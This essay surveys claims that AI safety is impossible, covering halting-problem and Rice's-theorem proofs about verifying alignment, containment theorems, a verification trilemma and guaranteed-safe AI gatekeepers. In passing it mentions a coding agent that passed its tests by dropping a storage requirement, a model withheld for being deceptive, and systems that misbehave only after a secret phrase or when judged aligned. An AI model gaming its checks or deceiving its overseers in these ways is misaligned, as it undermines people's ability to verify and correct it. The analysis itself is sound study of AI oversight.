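# Impossible in principle or unachievable in practice: two kinds of claim about AI safety

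## What "impossible" can mean in a claim about AI safety

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Part of the field concerns alignment. An AI system is aligned when its aims and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. An aligned system can still be unsafe for other people if it faithfully serves a user with bad intentions. Researchers use "guarantee" to mean a proof that a property holds in every case the proof covers, which is stronger than a low failure rate in tests. A million successful trials of a brake, for example, do not prove that it will work next time.

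Some researchers think nobody can make highly capable AI safe or aligned, but they don't all mean the same thing. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that alignment is founded on "a fundamental logical contradiction". People use machine learning because they cannot list every rule of safe behaviour, yet making the result safe would require examples that only such a list could supply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, calls alignment lethally difficult but says none of the difficulties he lists is impossible in principle. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes a similar, earlier remark by Yudkowsky that the problem is more likely "solvable but no one will get around to solving it in time".

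These two statements need different support. Yao's needs a valid derivation from true premises, and failed experiments cannot repair an error in that derivation. Yudkowsky's depends on facts about the methods, time and attempts that people actually have, so new facts can weaken or strengthen it, but refuting Yao's proof would not affect it.

The word "impossible" alone does not tell a reader which kind of support to ask for. In 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported the reaction of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The headline could mean either that a proof might rule out alignment or that people might fail to achieve it.

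### How strong the impossibility is, and how anyone knows

The phrase "impossible in principle" conflates two questions. The first is how strong the impossibility is, meaning what would have to be different for the thing to become possible. The second is how we know about it, meaning whether somebody proved it or inferred it from evidence.

Claims of impossibility vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists true sentences that contain "cannot" or a near equivalent but are true for quite different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

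Four grades of impossibility matter for AI. Something is logically impossible when it conflicts with the laws of logic (the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and physically impossible when it conflicts with the laws of nature. Computational impossibility comes in two forms. A question is undecidable when no single program gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. A problem is intractable when a program could solve it in theory, but the worst cases would need more computing time than could ever be available. Something is practically impossible, the weakest grade, when particular people will not manage it with the methods, time and attempts they have.

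How strong an impossibility is and how we know about it are separate questions, because even a very strong impossibility can rest on experience. For example, no amount of money or ingenuity will produce a perpetual motion machine, which would do work for ever without a supply of energy. Yet logic alone does not rule out such a machine, since a world in which energy appeared from nowhere would involve no contradiction. Physicists can deduce the impossibility from the conservation of energy, but they accept that law because it has survived its tests.

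A proof of impossibility can also be beyond dispute and yet easy to get around. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can trisect a general angle with a straightedge and compass. But Lipton (2009) points out in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* that slightly different tools, such as a ruler with two marks on it, solve the problem.

| What stands in the way | Example that people know by proof | Example that people know from evidence |
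|---|---|---|
| Logic or mathematics | Trisecting every angle with straightedge and compass | – |
| Laws of nature | – | Building a perpetual motion machine |
| Limits of computation | Writing one program that tells, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Finding a quick method for every puzzle whose answers are quick to check |
| People's methods and time | – | Flying from London to New York in under an hour |

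The proof column has gaps in the rows for nature and for people because any proof about the physical world needs at least one premise from experience. The puzzle entry is a mathematical statement (written P≠NP), but it is in the evidence column because computer scientists came to believe it without a proof. Scott Aaronson, in *Incompleteness ex machina*, put his confidence at about 98 per cent.

Evidence of this kind typically covers only known methods, but a proof of impossibility must also rule out methods that nobody has thought of. Aaronson's *The physicists and the wagon* illustrates this weakness with a parable. A group of physicists announce that pulling a wagon through a forest takes at least five oxen. They have looked up the strength of an ox, the weight of a wagon and the size of every forest within thirty miles. The computer scientists ask how they know that there is no way to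 pull a wagon without oxen. The physicists' figures may all be right, and they would settle the matter for anyone who owns only oxen, but they don't rule out other ways of pulling a wagon.

Many claims of impossibility rest on weaker grounds than the physicists had. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy also quotes on this, distinguishes between a mathematical proof from specified axioms and a confession that "I can't see any way to do that". He says that whenever he had called something impossible, he was making such a confession. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he says that other people don't usually use the word to refer to a strict proof either. Someone's failure to see a way to do something is some evidence that it is impossible, but it also partly reflects that person's own limits.

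### Analytic and empirical statements

Philosophers have older terms for the difference between proof and evidence, "analytic" and "synthetic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives an example of each. "Ophthalmologists are doctors" is analytic, because anyone who knows what the words mean seems able to know that it is true. "Ophthalmologists are rich" is synthetic, or empirical, because checking it also takes some knowledge of the world. Philosophers sometimes used "analytic", "necessary" and "knowable without experience" interchangeably, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* recounts. If they were right, the question of strength and the question of knowledge would be the same, but two twentieth-century arguments make that hard to believe.

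Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, called the belief in a sharp boundary between analytic and synthetic truths "ill founded". He compares two sentences. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic because it stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes that same truth only if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, and Quine asks what makes them so. A dictionary doesn't answer this, because it only reports how people talk. Testing whether one expression can replace the other in any sentence without making a truth false doesn't work either in a language without words like "necessarily". "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well apply to exactly the same animals, and would then pass the test although they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" to the language fixes the test, but one must already understand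 "analytic" to understand "necessarily", so the explanation is circular.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of the distinction survives. Gillian Russell (2014) reads Quine's arguments as limiting what kind of property analyticity can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet shown how analyticity could ground knowledge without experience in the way philosophers had hoped.

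Quine's criticism of the analytic-synthetic distinction leaves intact nearly everything an impossibility theorem about AI needs. He sees the major difficulty in synonymy, not in the truths of logic, and he accepts as fully transparent the synonymy a writer creates by introducing a new term as an abbreviation. Someone proving such a theorem stipulates what "aligned" means, adds assumptions and derives a conclusion. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe such a theorem as demonstrating that a problem is unsolvable "as described in the claim". The result has the form "if a system and a goal meet these assumptions, the system cannot reach the goal", and no experiment bears on it.

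Empirical evidence becomes relevant when someone applies the theorem. Anyone who says the proof covers real chatbots, and alignment in the ordinary sense, adds a factual claim that a real system and a real goal satisfy the theorem's assumptions. We can call this the application premise. It depends partly on whether the theorem's definition of "aligned" matches the ordinary meaning of the word, the kind of question Quine found hard to pin down. The rest of the premise can be tested by measurement.

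The other argument comes from Saul Kripke. On his view, nothing could be gold without having atomic number 79, and a metal with 78 protons would be something else. The statement that gold has atomic number 79 is therefore necessary, but chemists had to discover it and could not have learned it by thinking about the word "gold". Some philosophers disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and say that such a sentence expresses two propositions, one necessary and one that could have been false. Either way, an impossibility isn't weak merely because people learned of it by experiment. Nor does the lack of a proof that something is impossible show that it is possible. According to the same article, some mathematical truths may be unknowable. For all anyone can say, the impossibility of some kinds of alignment could be one of them.

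### What would refute each claim

The philosopher of science Karl Popper stressed that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. Laws of nature have this universal form and can be phrased as prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, for example, gives the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". In *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls that the Viennese cabinetmaker who trained him had spent years building models of one. People said it couldn't be made, the old man remarked, but "once it's been made they'll talk different". He was wrong about the physics, but right that a single working machine would refute the claim that none could be made.

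"No safe AI system can exist" is a prohibition of the same sort, so one safe system would refute it. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky observes that the claim covers "every possible mind design", including human minds, and that some humans are nice.

Failed designs cannot refute the claim that a safe AI system can exist, because even after a hundred failures the next design may work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns, since failing to find one in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Contradicting the claim requires a universal statement, such as a well-tested law of nature or an impossibility proof whose assumptions hold.

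Repeated failures can reasonably make a claim limited to a period of time more probable, such as "No company will build a safe superhuman system by 2035," though how much more is open to dispute. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures are weak evidence of a problem's difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility, because clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or provably impossible. This reasoning applies only to the extent that alignment is a clean algorithmic problem. Christiano allows that it may be messier, in which case he predicts a long list of fairly easy tasks.

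Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think AI control is solvable. Computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to an unsolvable class before working on it, and as of 2022 he knew of no rigorous argument that AI control is solvable even in principle. This is a fair criticism of research priorities, but not an argument that control is impossible. *A nonconstructive existence proof of aligned superintelligence*, one attempt to supply the missing argument, treats an AI system as an enormous table of inputs and outputs and contends that one of the possible tables must be an aligned superintelligence. A reader objected that writing a table as a circuit does not show that any such table is a superintelligence. The objection seems right, although the same reader expected aligned superintelligence to be logically possible.

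So far the logic favours whoever can produce one good example. The trouble is recognising it. Popper himself warned that scientists can disagree over whether an apparent counter-instance is genuine or a measurement error, and he compared their decision to a jury's verdict, which a later court may quash. Inspectors of a supposed perpetual motion machine would at least know to look for a hidden battery. With AI the difficulty lies deeper, because "safe" in the strict sense is itself a universal claim. Write G(*x*, *s*) for "system *x* behaves acceptably in situation *s*". Then:

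- *x* is safe if G(*x*, *s*) holds for every *s*;
- "no safe system exists" means that for every *x* there is some *s* in which G(*x*, *s*) fails.

To refute that second statement, someone must produce a system and establish that it behaves acceptably in every situation it might ever meet. Anyone can identify a black swan by looking at it, but no finite series of tests can establish how a system would behave in all those situations. One bad act is enough to show that a system is unsafe in the strict sense, while any number of good acts leaves open whether it is safe.

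Engineers can prove that a simple enough system is safe in every situation. Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, but he grants that a tic-tac-toe program can be checked line by line and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". The alternative is to require only a failure rate below some threshold. Tests can estimate that rate, though only roughly, and Yampolskiy notes that safety is notoriously hard to measure even in ordinary software. If a system passes such a test, this refutes only the claim that no system can pass it.

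### One sentence, many claims

"AI cannot be made safe" therefore has no truth value until someone fills in the goal, the systems and the limits on effort.

Claims about AI safety can concern very different goals. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems. One of the strictest, by Worley, says that an AI *A* is aligned with a human *H* over a set of choices if, for every pair *x* and *y*, U_H(*x*) ≤ U_H(*y*) implies U_A(*x*) ≤ U_A(*y*), where U_H and U_A measure how much each of them values an outcome. The AI fails this condition if it ranks even one pair in the opposite order from the human. Another definition on the list asks only for behaviour "broadly in line with what their human operators intend". A proof that no system can satisfy Worley's condition would not show that this looser one is impossible to satisfy.

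Writers often signal the strict reading with an adjective. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) holds that "perfect alignment" is unattainable and instead recommends a population of competing AIs whose goals only partly overlap. Brcic and Yampolskiy survey the theorems and conclude that the deductive ones rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. This leaves room for systems that are very probably secure. Yampolskiy answers that very probable security is worthless when human extinction is at stake, because "partial safety" does not exist there. That is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and it may be sound, but the theorems don't establish it. Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim of impossibility and also sets a far lower standard for success, since he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived.

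The range of systems a claim covers matters as much. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether it is aligned, but also that developers can build AIs with alignment guarantees from the ground up. These claims are consistent because the first concerns all systems and the second only some. Yampolskiy restricts his analysis to the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work. His list also includes the demand that nobody ever create an unaligned AI. Building one safe system would not meet this demand, because somebody else could still build a dangerous one. An official deciding whether to permit a release usually needs to know about the particular model up for release, and a claim about all possible systems, or about some of them, may be of little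 help.

Limits on effort and means are the easiest part to overlook, because writers tend to leave them in the assumptions. Yao's argument concerns machine learning, so its conclusion does not automatically extend to systems built in other ways. Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, state their condition openly. They model a game in which an AI advises a defender while an attacker listens, and they prove that as long as the advice is public, there is a trade-off between helping the defender and not helping the attacker. They then ask whether the AI could shape what it shares so that only the defender benefits. As with the marks on the ruler, the practical question is whether anyone has to keep to the condition.

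## Proofs that safety cannot be verified for every system

The best-known impossibility proofs about AI safety show that no single method can correctly classify every possible system as safe or unsafe. They leave open whether safe systems exist. The proofs build on a result about ordinary computer programs that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in the 1930s.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

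Some programs stop and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers stops once it has the sum, while one that counts upwards in search of the largest number never stops. The halting problem is to find one method that determines, correctly and in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Running the program and waiting can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow.

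Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose somebody has written a perfect halting checker, H, which takes a program and an input and outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever". A program is itself a piece of text, so we can feed it to another program, or even to itself. This lets us build a program D that works as follows:

1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether P stops when P's input is its own text.
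3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and it stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so a perfect H cannot exist. The argument depends only on H's answers, not on how H reaches them, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of, unlike the reasoning of the physicists in Aaronson's oxen example.

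Gabriel Melo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same argument to alignment. They imagine an AI model that contains a copy of the alignment verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces a misaligned output, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it behaves well. The verifier is therefore wrong about this model whichever verdict it gives.

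In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that not only halting but every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover a program's length, which is not semantic and is easy to measure.

The proof can be illustrated with the property "answers every input with a polite sentence". Let Q be a program that always outputs "Good morning". To find out whether some program M stops on an input *i*, we can build a new program M′ that, whatever input it receives, first runs M on *i*, discards the result, and then does what Q does. If M stops on *i*, M′ outputs "Good morning" for every input and has the property. If M runs forever, M′ never outputs anything and lacks the property. A perfect checker for politeness could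 therefore be used as a perfect checker for halting, which cannot exist.

This version of the proof works only if a program that never answers lacks the property. Melo and colleagues do not state this condition in their sketch of the proof. "Never outputs an insult" does not meet it, because a program that runs forever in silence has that property. The proof can be repaired by choosing a Q that does output insults, so that M′ outputs an insult exactly when M stops. "Never does harm" is the same kind of property.

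### A program that does harm only if another program stops

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to prove a theorem about dangerous AI. They assume a best case, in which people have already written a perfectly reliable set of control rules. Applying the rules, they say, requires a function Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running program R on input D will harm humans and FALSE if not. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks R if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

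They then define a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, and afterwards calls HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. T itself can harm nobody, because it is isolated. There are two cases:

- if T stops on I, HaltHarm goes on to HarmHumans() and people come to harm;
- if T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far and nobody does.

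So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is TRUE exactly when T halts on I. A perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so no perfect harm checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory), receives the state of the world as part of its input, and can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that containing such a machine is "incomputable".

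The theorem depends on its definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it run otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent all harm from it but fail the second requirement, so the theorem does not rule this out. Nor does it rule out a checker that lets a program run only after finding a proof that it is harmless. Such a checker would allow HaltHarm only when it could prove that T never stops. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would block some harmless ones, and the theorem implies that no improvement could remove all of these errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many useful systems are blocked, which cannot be determined by an argument about halting.

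Alfonseca and colleagues think that restricting a superintelligence enough to verify it would make it useless for the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They grant that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as intended, works for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as train scheduling. But a superintelligence would run on a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation.

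This is a judgement about engineering, not a step in the proof, and part of it now looks wrong. A program isn't necessarily hard to check just because its language can express every computation. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data gives back exactly the original. The proof covers unlimited possible inputs, and Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs, has verified it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). None of this conflicts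 with Turing or Rice, who proved only that no single method succeeds on every program.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is a very small Turing machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. The record holder among machines with five working states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 nobody had proved whether about forty other five-state machines ever stop. No general method can determine this for machines of every size. But in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by finding arguments that suited the particular machines, and a computer checked the proof.

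Real computers also differ from Turing machines in having limited memory. A computer with *m* bits of memory has only 2^*m* possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will loop forever. Whether it stops is therefore always decidable in theory, but the question is intractable in practice. A single megabit of memory allows about 2^1,000,000 states, and Melo and colleagues note that checking one computer would require a much bigger one, and checking that would require one bigger still.

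The gap between the theorem and practical safety is familiar from everyday life. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no one has proved that opening a phone app will not start a nuclear war, yet people open apps all day, confident that it won't. They say it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That seems right, but whether it would be justified is a question about evidence. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* goes further, relying on their theorem, among other results, to call the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable", but it still recommends formal verification, monitoring and human oversight. These positions are compatible because Haider rules out complete control, which would require fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring its safety in all possible scenarios.

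### Sound, complete and fast

If a perfect checker is out of reach, we can ask what an imperfect one has to give up. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, sets out a trilemma. A verifier takes an AI system and returns the verdict "aligned" or "unaligned", and one would like it to be three things:

- **sound**: every system that it certifies is aligned;
- **complete**: it certifies every aligned system, with a certificate that holds over the full range of inputs;
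- **tractable**: its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system, such as *n*² or *n*³, as opposed to 2^*n*.

Agarwal argues that a verifier can achieve any two of these but never all three. A verifier that always outputs "aligned" is fast and never rejects a good system, but it passes every bad one. Exhaustive solvers can be sound and complete for simple properties of small networks, but their running time is exponential in the worst case. Other tools are sound and fast but certify only a limited region of inputs.

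The paper bases the trilemma on two barriers. One, which Agarwal calls the semantic barrier, is a limit on computation. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. A method that was quick in every case would therefore prove that P=NP, which computer scientists generally believe is false. For architectures that can perform any computation, Rice's theorem makes the problem undecidable.

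Agarwal remarks that this last result does not apply to deployed language models. They have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can process at once) and store numbers with finite precision, so they are not Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires. The result that applies to them is the one about NP-hardness, which concerns the worst cases.

The statistical barrier is a limit on information. A fast verifier has time to test a system on only finitely many inputs. If the system must behave well on infinitely many, some other system could give the same answers on every tested input and misbehave on others.

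Agarwal illustrates this with about the simplest AI system imaginable. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. We call it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, which means that θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, although they rarely differ:

| Query *x* | Output if θ = 0.04 (aligned) | Output if θ = 0.06 (misaligned) |
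|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

If all the verifier's queries miss the gap between 0.04 and 0.06, it receives identical answers from both systems and has to give both the same verdict. The verifier is therefore unsound if it certifies them and incomplete if it rejects them.

That is correct, but the queries don't have to miss the gap. The verifier is given the requirement θ ≤ 0.05, so it can try *x* = 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise. This single query separates the two systems, and it gives the right verdict on every system in the family except the one with θ exactly 0.05, which is aligned but gets rejected. A verifier that can read θ judges that system correctly too. It compares θ with 0.05 and is sound, complete and fast over the infinite range of inputs.

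Agarwal also derives a numerical bound, which seems at first to contradict this but depends on setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the queries are fixed. Any *n* queries leave at least one interval of width 1/(*n* + 1) or more without a query in it. If the boundary is in the middle of that interval, a sound verifier must reject all the aligned systems in the interval, a stretch at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the boundary at 0.05, it rejects every aligned system with θ above 0. A verifier that knew the requirement beforehand would put a query at the boundary.

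The general proof also depends on restricting the verifier to a system's answers to finitely many queries. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters. But the proof's claim that two systems which answer all the queries identically must receive the same verdict follows only if the verifier ignores everything except their answers. Under that restriction, the statistical barrier is real, and it is much more serious for richer systems than in the threshold example. A language model might behave well except after one secret phrase, and testing it on prompts that lack the phrase would not reveal this.

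The restriction does not apply to verifiers that examine a system's internals. The paper opens with the example of a sorting algorithm, which people trust because they can prove that it puts every admissible list in order. Agarwal's experiment provides another example, using a small network with 32 hidden units trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a certain square of inputs. The verifier, interval bound propagation, uses the network's weights (the numbers set by training) to calculate a guaranteed minimum output over a whole region at once. It certified regions of up to 49 per cent of the square, each containing infinitely many points, without querying any of them.

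For the full square, the guaranteed minimum was 0.0002, far below 0.5, so the verifier could not certify it. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts, but that barrier is a limit on queries, and the verifier makes no queries. A likelier explanation is that such bounds become too pessimistic over large regions. The network may also break the rule somewhere in the square, since it was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points. In that case, it should not be certified.

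The trilemma still holds if no quick method exists for NP-complete problems, because it then follows from the semantic barrier alone. That barrier also applies to verifiers that read the weights, though only in the worst case. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if a quick method existed, but this again holds only for verifiers restricted to queries. A verifier with a quick method could use the weights to check the properties that Katz and colleagues studied.

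Whether the restriction holds in practice depends on who is checking. An outside auditor may have only a chat window, while the developer has the weights but can't yet do much with them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "just completely intractable to reason about". Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the existing tools. For large language models, then, the restriction comes close to describing how people work today, but the limits of current tools impose it, not a theorem.

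### Building systems that people can check

Engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have a desired property and combining them in ways that provably preserve it. Any system built this way in finitely many steps also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. Halting is the simplest example. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and therefore halts, as does a stack of a hundred layers.

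For alignment, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A judge program checks each input together with the model's output and approves or disapproves. If it disapproves, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to approve. The combined system is then aligned by the judge's standard, whatever model it contains, provided that model always halts. The filter takes extra computing time, and the stock answers may be of little use. The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is writing a judge that captures what people want.

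They also describe how easily such a guarantee breaks. A language model could in principle generate text forever, so developers stop it after a set number of steps. But if someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, nothing guarantees that the loop will end. They suggest adding an overall step counter. Even then, a judge that approves outputs one at a time may miss harm that arises from a series of them. For instance, a program that reads a company's files and a program that sends email may each be harmless but together leak the files, so the safety of the combination needs its own proof.

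The most ambitious plan of this kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which establishes that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

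In one version, which the co-author Steve Omohundro defends, the AI must supply a proof with each proposed action, and a "gatekeeper" allows the action only if the proof is valid. Like the cautious checker, the gatekeeper avoids the halting problem because it can reject anything without a valid proof, so it doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is easy, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People would need to understand only those lines, not the AI or its proofs.

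The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model will be safe in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for a thousand steps, but only about 37 per cent for ten thousand. Partly for this reason, the paper suggests running an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

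Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 ruled out certain bugs, but it did not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee that the landing would succeed. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. Simulating a single, very simple cell for twenty minutes took a leading research effort in 2022, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must then show that the model matches the world.

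Nora Ammann, one of the plan's co-authors, responds to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She largely agrees with them about the weights of large models, and says that the plan does not seek guarantees about those weights. She argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right every time, and if temperatures below 50 degrees are safe, the proof needs nothing more. Omohundro makes a similar point about machines that synthesise DNA. A biosafety board can list the permitted sequences, and the proof then has to show only that the machine makes nothing else, which does not require simulating a human body.

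These replies work best where a cautious description is easy to give. The list of sequences leaves the board to decide which sequences are safe. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how one would produce a cautious description of human psychology, which an AI that talks to people would need. Another suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate anyone and limiting the AI to shorter messages, but added that nobody knows the number. A third critic called the whole plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project.

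Later work has mostly addressed the easier cases. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple directed at first and Ammann directs now. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI models for the job because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The money, which Ammann puts at £18 million in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, went into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where there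 is a precedent. In an earlier American military project, provably correct software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 statement of research goals, also lists guaranteed safety by design, including ways to build systems from smaller verified components. The successes so far, including Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries, are for conventional software. Dickson had said that formal verification works there, so these successes don't refute him. But they count against the old objection that proofs take too much expert labour to be practical for large programs.

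As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the programs that check them and the statements they prove. A checker can have faults of its own. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, and advises further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by an AI. The statement proved may also leave out something important. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed its tests. A proof would have allowed the same change if its specification had omitted storage.

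Ammann likewise expects trust to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. The specification for a compression program fits in one sentence. But Dalrymple and colleagues find that requiring a chatbot never to give harmful advice would take a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

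## Proofs that human values cannot be fully inferred, combined or satisfied together

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification, and writing one requires finding out what people want. Their behaviour is one source of evidence. If they want different things, someone has to combine their wishes, and an AI that serves some may have to neglect others. Theorems limit each of these steps. Unlike Rice's theorem, most of these theorems are not about computation, so they would apply even to a machine that could compute anything.

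### Inferring what people want from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. This function assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function.

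Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives one action for each situation, and an explanation (*p*, R) fits if *p*(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

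Even then, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Suppose that Maria takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Let R give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternative. Here are three reward functions that she might have:

| Weather and action | R | −R | No preferences |
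|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, takes umbrella | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rain, leaves umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, takes umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, leaves umbrella | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A perfect maximiser of R chooses the action with the highest R for the day's weather, so it takes the umbrella on wet days and leaves it behind on dry ones. A perfect minimiser of −R behaves the same way, and so does an agent with no preferences that follows a fixed habit. On a wet day, an assistant trying to help Maria should hand her the umbrella if she is maximising R. If she is minimising −R, it should hide the umbrella, because she reliably does what is worst for her. If she has no preferences and is following a habit, nothing the assistant does matters to her.

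The potential loss is large. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall from the best possible result under R and its shortfall under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst results under R. At least one of the two shortfalls is therefore at least half that gap.

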